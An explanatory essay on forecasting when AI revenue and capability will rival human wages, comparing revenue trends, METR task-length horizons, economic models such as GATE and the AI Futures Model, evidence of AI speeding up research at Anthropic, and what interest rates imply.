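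People also have a poor record of predicting when a trend will level off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how forecasters predicted year after year that solar power installation was about to level off, while it kept growing at the same rate. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school predicted that METR's trend in task length would flatten, but it had not flattened when the next AI model came out. Fast growth can't continue forever, but that alone is no reason to expect it to slow this year.

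Revenue does have a known ceiling, though, which is the output of the world economy. Erdil's figures imply that this is a little over $100 trillion a year. If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would exceed half of that within six years and all of it within seven. Growth therefore has to slow by then unless AI makes the economy much larger. Erdil thinks it eventually will, because revenue from AI that does much of the world's work would fund more chips, factories and research. But he expects this to begin only after AI has automated much of the economy, which is too late to bring the date forward by much. He puts the chance that AI research speeds up tenfold over the next decade, without many more chips, at about 10%.

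The date implied by steady tripling is therefore best treated as an early limit for the wage-bill ratio. A slowdown of 20% or 30% is a reasonable guess for the median, but those two guesses give dates 20 years apart.

### What AI revenue includes

NVIDIA's sales are a convenient measure because a public company has to report them every quarter, but they don't measure what customers pay for AI work. By Erdil's estimates, buyers spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's chips in 2024, while the whole AI industry earned perhaps a few tens of billions. Chip sales reflect what buyers expect AI to earn later, so they could collapse without AI becoming less useful, or boom before AI has replaced any workers.

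The sales of AI companies are closer to wages, but a forecaster who adds them up has to avoid counting the same money twice. If an office worker pays $30 for a writing app, the app's maker pays $20 of that to OpenAI, and OpenAI pays $10 of the $20 to a cloud company, the three companies report a total of $60 in revenue, although the customer spent only $30.

Companies also count sales through partners differently. In September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $70 billion. Axios reported in October that it was $20 billion lower. The higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

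That choice made a difference of 40%, or half a doubling. If growth is steady, raising the $100 billion starting point by 40% brings the $55 trillion date forward by less than four months. With Erdil's slowdown, the date moves forward by about six years, because the higher start removes half a doubling from the end, where doublings take longest. An accounting convention shouldn't affect the date that much, which is another reason not to take any single date from this method very seriously.

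A more basic limitation is that competition can hold revenue far below the value of the work. The price of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen about 13-fold a year. If revenue tripled in a year while customers kept buying the same level of performance, AI companies would be selling 39 times as much work. Many customers instead move to better, more expensive models, so the actual increase is smaller, but revenue growth still understates growth in the amount of AI work.

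Competition also affects how much revenue AI companies would earn once AI had automated remote work. Suppose AI did all $20 trillion worth of remote work at a tenth of the human cost, and competition pushed prices down to that cost. AI companies would then earn $2 trillion a year. With a 30% slowdown, revenue reaches $2 trillion in about five and a half years and $20 trillion in 21. In this scenario, a forecast that used $20 trillion as its threshold would date the automation of remote work about 15 years too late.

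Revenue per chip is a useful check on how productive AI is. Erdil estimated in 2025 that AI earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent chip, which is roughly the world's output per person. The figure had stayed about the same since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had improved enormously, so almost all the growth in revenue had come from running more chips. Patel's estimate of what an H100 could earn as a human-level software engineer, over $250,000 a year, is 25 times as high. If AI gets close to that, revenue could grow much faster than the number of chips, and Erdil's forecast of a slowdown would be too pessimistic while that lasted. Erdil expected no dramatic increase in revenue per chip before AI automates the economy, and thought it might even fall by 2030.

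### How METR measures task length

METR measures AI progress in human working time instead of dollars. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed the measure, called a time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths, which can be written as

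P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%. If b is 1, the success rate is 80% when t is a quarter of h. METR also publishes this 80% horizon.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, not by how long an agent can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Doing many short tasks doesn't give an agent a long horizon, because a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

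A model with a two-hour horizon can also have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. The time horizon rose to 4 minutes with GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes with o1 (December 2024), 3 hours with GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that models such as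 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, the task-length horizon grew about 600-fold in three and a half years, doubling every four or five months. The pace has probably increased. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Faisal gives a recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

The newest time horizon estimates are the least certain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, growing from the bottom of that range to the top takes 13 months. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long a human would need for them. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that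 take eight hours or more. METR later warned that the test couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but they also rely on estimated human times.

If the horizon is now about 40 hours, the trend gives these waiting times:

| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | First doubling in 3.6 months, then growth slows 30% per doubling |
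|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 7 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 40 months | 55 months |

The slowdown delays the task-length forecast much less than the revenue forecast. Task length needs fewer than six more doublings to reach a working year, while revenue needs more than nine to reach the world's wage bill, and the last few doublings add most of the delay. A task length of one working year by mid-2031 is therefore a fairly cautious extrapolation, though its implications for wages are harder to judge.

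### What a long task has to do with a paid job

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate jobs. One reason is that the people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. Someone who already knows the project may finish the same work in a tenth of the time, so a task that takes that person a week could be a ten-week task on METR's scale.

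An employer who needs 80% success instead of 50% needs AI with a horizon about four times as long, if b is 1. Together, the two adjustments multiply the necessary horizon by 40, which is 5.3 doublings. AI that has just reached a one-week horizon would then need another 19 months at the recent pace, or 37 months at the older one, to do an experienced programmer's one-week tasks 80% of the time. It would reach that level between mid-2028 and the end of 2029.

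This date still applies only to tidy, self-contained programming tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that the tasks never require working with other agents, rarely penalize mistakes, and seldom limit the agent's resources. METR acknowledges these differences and found that agents do worse on messier tasks, but Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He also objects that the data on how long humans take to do the tasks come from a small, unrepresentative group.

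METR's own update supports part of the criticism. It included open-ended tasks, such as designing a new test for AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't find any of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, but much of the pay in a modern economy is for work that a computer can't check.

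A forecaster also has to assume that a task's length is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. This seems true within software but may not hold elsewhere. In the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as freelance projects got longer. At OpenAI, the kind of work matters more than the length. TechRadar reports that between August and October, success rates were 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Success rates differed by only 11 percentage points between tasks of two to four hours and tasks twice as long.

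METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves differ widely. It expects horizons for all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some office task is a hundredth of the one for programming but grows equally fast, it is nearly seven doublings behind, a delay of two years at the recent pace or almost four at the older one. These delays aren't very long, so the crucial assumption is that horizons grow equally fast where results are hard to check.

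### An extrapolation from ordinary office tasks

Researchers can avoid some of these conversions by testing ordinary work directly. METR's results suggest that AI can go from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech points out in *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) that workers could be caught unprepared if the same happened across the economy. The research group studied text-based work tasks and presents its results as overturning this view of sudden surges. If the trend it found continues, AI will succeed at such tasks 80% to 95% of the time on average by 2029, with work of minimally sufficient quality.

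At those success rates, whether AI matches human wages would depend on its price and the cost of checking its work. If a person redid the failures on a task that pays $600, the AI's attempt and the review together would have to cost less than $480 at 80% success, or $570 at 95%. AI could stay under that limit on a great many text-based tasks, as long as reviewing the work didn't take most of the time a person would need to do it.

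The study's 2029 forecast is for individual tasks, not whole jobs. If a job consists of 20 different tasks and AI has a 90% chance of doing each one acceptably, its chance of doing all 20 is only 12%, assuming that the failures are independent. Even with a high average success rate, AI could almost always fail at a few tasks in each job. "Minimally sufficient" work is also much easier to produce than the work of a professional in the top tenth, which is the standard in the LEAP question about AGI. These differences help explain how a forecast of 2029 for most text-based tasks can be compatible with LEAP's median forecast of 2050 for every desk occupation.

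### Records of real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the trend in task length no longer reflects real work. He cites data that OpenAI and Google published in the autumn of 2026 on how often agents complete tasks for their own staff. Google's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes, their "80% horizon". OpenAI's figure was 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for faulty tools and requests that were ambiguous or impossible. Extrapolations from METR's data give 80% horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

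The speed of experts explains much of this gap. Naam acknowledges that METR and others already expected experts on their own projects to be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is about 3- or 4-fold, which is less than two doublings at OpenAI and about two at Google. At the recent pace, AI would close it in six or seven months. Even the whole 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 18 months. These delays are short enough to leave the overall forecast much the same, provided that real-world ability is growing as fast as METR's trend.

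Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations had projected. OpenAI's own figures give some idea of why. It reports that between March and October, its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. We can fit METR's type of curve to the two results for each month, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

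| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These are rough estimates from two data points a month, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the tasks used to estimate them. But they suggest that both sides are partly right. The length of task that agents complete half the time has been growing almost as fast as METR's trend, while the length they complete reliably has hardly changed. In the fitted curve, b fell from 1 to 0.66, which means that failure now depends less on task length, but something else still makes agents fail on short tasks.

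Some of those failures may have little to do with ability. If one request in ten is impossible as written, and b is 1, the measured 80% horizon is half what it would otherwise be. Naam tries to correct for this, but the size of the correction is uncertain, and small errors in it change the 80% horizon a lot. Harder requests from OpenAI's staff may also hide some of the progress. METR's test gives every model a fixed set of solvable tasks, so neither problem affects it in the same way.

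Defenders of METR's trend can also cite its investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Zvi stresses METR's conclusion that AI's help with research probably explains most of the speed-up, and he sees no clear bottleneck to stop it. If AI's help does explain most of it, agents can be very valuable to an employer without being reliable on long tasks. Naam replies that Anthropic withheld the most compelling evidence, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

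Unaided success is also a stricter test than wage parity requires. In OpenAI's September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that needed two ten-minute interventions on a six-hour task would fail a test of unaided work, but the human time would cost under 6% of what a person would earn for the whole task. OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took, so the real saving could be much smaller.

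Which trend to use therefore depends on how hard it is to check the work and recover from a failure. Extending the rough figures for OpenAI's research tasks suggests that AI would complete week-long tasks 50% of the time by mid-2028, but 80% of the time only around 2038. The earlier date is more relevant when mistakes are easy to notice and fix, as when a program either runs or doesn't. The later date is a better guide for work in which an unnoticed error can ruin weeks of later effort, unless progress on reliability speeds up.

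## Modelling the path from computing power to automated work

A model has an equation that connects chips to what AI can do, so a forecaster who learns that new chip factories will open two years late can change the supply of chips, leave everything else alone and calculate the date again. Someone who has only extended a trend line for AI revenue to 2035 can't tell from the line how far to move the date, because it doesn't include causes. Models can also include feedback, such as AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, while a fitted curve captures feedback only if it has already begun.

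A model needs many more assumptions than extrapolating a trend does, and some of them are little better than guesses. But everyone can see these guesses and argue about them one at a time.

### Two early models and their dates

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first used biology to estimate how much calculation it would take to train such an AI. The lowest estimate was about 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The highest was about 10⁴¹, for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Cotra then projected how much training companies could afford each year as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. The forecast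 date is when companies can first afford enough training to produce transformative AI.

Cotra's 2020 model gave a median date of about 2050. She moved it to about 2040 in 2022, and the latest evidence has moved her views much further. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the recent acceleration compounds. The weak point of the 2020 model was always its estimate of how much training would be required. Even if companies could afford ten times as much training each year as the year before, they would need 17 years to get from the lowest estimate to the highest.

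In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do some tasks raises output and speeds up research, bringing forward the AI that can do the rest. In his model, AI can do all cognitive tasks in around 2040, only about three years after it can do a fifth of them, measured by economic value. Davidson has since built a simpler model, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes among its methods. This simpler model predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating.

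Both original dates now look too late to the people who forecast them. The structure of the two models has held up better, and more recent models reuse most of it.

### How GATE connects investment to output

GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, extends this kind of feedback to the whole economy. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, and "endogenous" means that the model calculates investment and growth instead of taking them as given. It works in a loop:

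1. Each year, the economy divides its output between consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, and AI. The AI budget pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software.
2. Chips and better software together increase effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it.
3. Some of the compute goes into training. The larger the training run, the larger the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do.
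4. The rest of the compute runs the trained AI, which supplies digital workers for those tasks. People move to the tasks that are left.
5. Output rises, so there is more to invest the next year.

With GATE's default settings, world output grows by more than 20% a year while people are still doing some of the tasks. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected American growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, even after rapid AI progress. GATE's assumptions explain much of the difference. The model divides output in the way that best serves people in the long run, as if investors could see what was coming, and in its basic form companies start using AI for a task as soon as that is profitable. In practice, companies take years to reorganise, and investors disagree about whether AI is a bubble. Epoch AI presents GATE as a sandbox for users to test their own assumptions, so its default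 growth rates are best read as what could happen with very few obstacles.

### Why human wages can rise first and fall later

In a model like GATE, wages rise while people are still needed for some tasks, because everything AI produces has to be combined with human work, which makes that work more valuable. Wages fall once AI can do the remaining tasks too.

A much smaller model shows the effect. Let f be the share of tasks that AI can do, C the number of AI workers and L the number of human workers. An AI worker does its tasks exactly as fast as a person would. If the economy can't easily replace one task with more of another (an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.5), total output is

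Y = 1 ÷ [f²/C + (1 − f)²/L]

Under competition, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. This is Y²(1 − f)²/L² for a person and Y²f²/C² for an AI. In the table, L is 1, the starting wage is 1 and the numbers of AI workers are invented. In the last row, people and AI can do all the same tasks, so output equals the total number of workers, 41.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workers per human | Output | Human wage | Earnings of one AI worker | Output multiple | Wage-bill ratio |
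|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | 1.6 | 1.44 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 10 | 8.4 | 4.43 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 20 | 19.8 | 3.92 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 100% | 40 | 41 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |

The human wage more than quadruples and then falls back to its starting level. When AI can do 75% of tasks, all AI workers together earn nearly as much as all human workers, but a single AI worker still earns less than a tenth of a human wage.

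From that row to the last, the output multiple rises about 11-fold, but AI workers' earnings rise only 2.5-fold. The rest of the increase comes from human pay falling to less than a quarter of its peak. An agent five times as fast as a person would count as five AI workers, so it would earn one human wage in the 90% row and five in the last. Measured against the starting wage, the same agent would earn about four wages in the 90% row and five in the last, so most of the change again comes from lower human pay. Anyone forecasting when AI will earn "five times human wages" should therefore say whether they mean the wage at the time or a fixed one.

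The wage in the last row falls no further than 1 because this small economy needs nothing except workers. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett considers what happens when production also needs things that are harder to multiply than AI. His starting point is a standard production function,

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (now including AI that can replace people at every task), K is physical capital, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to at most 1. The wage is what one more unit of labour adds, a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ.

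Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If AI makes the labour supply ten times as large and nothing else changes, wages are multiplied by 10 to the power −0.4, or about 0.4, so they fall by about 60%. If factories, roads and machines also increase tenfold, wages stay the same. Better technology could also offset the fall if A rose 2.5-fold. Whether wages fall soon after AI can do every job depends on which of these three grows fastest. Barnett thinks AI could well outpace physical capital at first, since the world's computing power doubles every few years and the American railway network can't be doubled that quickly. But he also thinks AI-driven innovation may keep wages up for many years.

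Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run. Land and energy are limited, and technology can't improve forever, so extra labour must eventually push wages down even if capital keeps pace. How soon depends heavily on how important those limited resources are. If land receives 5% of income in a production function like this one, labour and capital would have to grow about 10²⁶-fold, with no new technology, before wages fell by 95%. The argument is much stronger if land is hard to replace, because its share of income then rises as it becomes scarce, whereas this type of function keeps that share fixed.

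Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage at something, meaning work where AI's lead over them is smallest. Barnett accepts this and points out that it guarantees people a job but not decent pay. If a robot costs $2 an hour and cleans five rooms an hour, a person who cleans one room an hour can't charge more than 40 cents an hour.

His own estimate is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence level (what a person needs to stay alive) before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. He used the model to inform these judgements but did not calculate them from it. He also allowed for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to deal with people.

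### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has a model that focuses on research at AI companies. Better chips and algorithms increase effective compute, which makes AI better at programming. The first major milestone is the automated coder, an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Automated coders speed up experiments, and AI also improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Software then improves faster, which increases effective compute again.

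This loop leads to two later milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would include all white-collar work.

The project has updated its dates three times in 2026.

| Update | Median dates | What moved them |
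|---|---|---|
| April | Automated coder: Daniel Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and a lower requirement |
| August | Automated coder: slightly earlier than in April. Superhuman AI researcher: end of 2028 for Kokotajlo, about 2030 for Lifland | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November | Superhuman AI researcher: 2027 for all the forecasters | METR's report on Anthropic |

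A company that could replace its best researchers with AI could presumably replace its programmers too, so the November forecast implies an automated coder in 2027 at the latest.

In the spring, the model still used time horizons to forecast when AI would become an automated coder. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that after seeing METR's newer results, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one. That threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. The faster doubling time probably accounts for most of the remaining year.

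The size of that cut shows how weak the link is between task length and replacing engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they don't know which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or even whether any finite one would. In August they therefore added two other methods. One estimates how much revenue the leading AI company would have when it reached the milestone. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

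The uplift method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. If u is the uplift today, U is the uplift of an automated coder and T is the doubling time, the wait is

T × log₂[(U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. These values give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The table changes one value at a time, using other figures the group discusses.

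| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift of an automated coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The requirement has little effect on the forecast date here, unlike in the time-horizon method, but the present uplift has a large effect. The uplift of 4 comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. The 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, and METR believes the study's estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The forecasts differ by more than two and a half years largely because forecasters disagree about the present uplift, which a good experiment could settle.

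All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same people chose the values for all three methods, and the group acknowledges that it may have unintentionally leaned towards its existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's forecasts were overconfident. He lowered his modelled chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland's date for the milestone is also later than the model's, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

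All these dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. The dates would be later if a government or an industry agreement slowed AI development.

None of the project's milestones includes a price. An automated coder is worth more to its owner than all the human engineers, so reaching that milestone resembles a wage-bill ratio above 1 within one department, but measured by value instead of payment. The coder could still cost more to run than the engineers' salaries. That probably wouldn't last long, because prices for a given level of performance have been falling fast. But a top-expert-dominating AI in 2028 might take another year or more to cost less than an ordinary office worker, and longer if chips were scarce.

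### Testing the feedback loop at Anthropic

The AI Futures Model depends on AI speeding up AI research, and until recently outsiders had almost no direct evidence of how much it does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to estimate the speedup. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

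METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, though the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues use the same figure.

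A speed-up of 1.7 may sound modest, but researchers must have become faster by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, sets out the reasoning for a doubling of overall progress:

1. Progress comes from both computing power and better software. If each normally contributes half, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software normally contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
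2. Software research needs experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, making software progress n times as fast without more chips takes n² times as much research labour, which is 4 to 9 times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months it takes even more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra's rough answer is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as fast.

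Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12-fold in an informal poll. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers such polls very weak evidence, because people answer without much thought and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's. Step 2 is also sensitive to the assumed exponent, which reflects how much researchers matter relative to experiments. A threefold speed-up in software needs 4.8 times as much labour if the exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.5, and 39 times as much if it is 0.3.

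Cotra's figure would mean AI adds the work of nine researchers for each one Anthropic employs. OpenAI researchers' answers about what they would give up to keep their agents implied that AI adds the work of only 0.67 of a researcher. Anthropic's best unreleased models may well be more useful than the agents OpenAI's staff were using, but probably not 13 times as useful, so at least one of these methods must be badly wrong.

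METR's estimate supports the AI Futures Model's premise that AI can greatly speed up AI research, but the model forecast the speed-up poorly. In August, even Kokotajlo's version put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure. The median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures is February 2027. Requiring the futures to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well makes the date later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

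Overall, they forecast that this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 for a similar milestone, assuming it arrives this century.

There are good reasons not to adopt the November dates unchanged. Filtering relies on the rarest 4% of futures in a model that has just made a large error, and the group hasn't been able to explain why. The methods also share much of their evidence, so a mistake in METR's estimate would move most of them together. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true acceleration as low as 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be 1.24, leaving little to explain. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman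 AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Outsiders also can't check METR's work properly and have to rely on its judgement, because Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, which is a reasonable motive. The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

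### The case for bottlenecks

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it may not be able to double it again, because the research activities it can't speed up take a growing share of the time. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an example in which AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. If we treat research as a series of steps, those numbers imply that engineering took about 35% of the time before the speedup. Even infinitely fast engineering would then make overall progress only 1/(1 − 0.35), or about 1.5, times as fast.

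METR's figure of 1.7 is above that limit. If it is right, AI must already be helping with other parts of research, or engineering was a larger part of the work than these figures imply. The bottleneck argument therefore has to rest on something AI can't easily replace, most plausibly computing power for experiments, since a researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish.

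Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much more research each doubling of software quality requires than the last, and on how much each doubling speeds up research. Suppose each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because good ideas become harder to find, and the first takes 12 months. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, the next one takes 1.5/2 as long, or nine months, and ten doublings take less than four years. But if a shortage of chips limits the speedup to 1.4 times, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last and ten take almost 14 years, so progress slows even though better software still speeds up research.

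METR's report is little help in telling these two cases apart, because one year of faster progress is consistent with both. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further gains within 12 months. According to Infobae, METR also said that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

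Progress can also have a one-time speedup largely unrelated to feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A new type of model can raise the growth rate for a while without making the next improvement easier to find. METR thinks that other factors played a larger role than AI assistance in late 2025. The AI Futures forecasts depend on AI assistance having overtaken those factors during 2026. The passages that Anthropic removed include METR's reasons for believing that this happened.

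### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer a check on all these models. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that if investors expected AI to cause very rapid growth, long-term interest rates would already be high. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so lenders have to offer them more to save. The usual formula is

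r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is the expected growth in consumption per person. θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and ρ measures how impatient they are. People who think AI might kill everyone also have less reason to save, which raises ρ. High expectations of either prosperity or extinction should therefore push interest rates up.

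With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and ordinary growth of 1.5%, the formula gives a real rate of 2.5%. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about that much in 2025. If everyone expected growth of 20% a year to begin in ten years, average growth over the 30 years would be 13.8% and the bonds would have to yield 14.8%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in 2023 that markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years.

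Current yields are strong evidence that investors aren't certain a boom will happen, but much weaker evidence that they consider it unlikely. A bond is most valuable to its owner in a future where people are relatively poor, so its price depends mainly on the futures without a boom. The table shows what a bond that pays $100 in 30 years would be worth today, after inflation, for different probabilities of the same boom.

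| Chance of a boom | Price of the bond | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $47.20 | 2.5% |
| 10% | $42.60 | 2.8% |
| 25% | $35.70 | 3.4% |
| 50% | $24.20 | 4.7% |
| 100% | $1.20 | 14.8% |

A 10% chance adds only about 0.3 percentage points, which would be hard to notice among the other things that move interest rates. A 50% chance adds more than two points, which is hard to reconcile with yields near 2.5%. Investors as a group therefore seem much more sceptical than the AI Futures Project. They could still agree with the economists who expect both cheap AI programmers by 2030 and ordinary growth, because AI could match human wages in many jobs without causing a boom.

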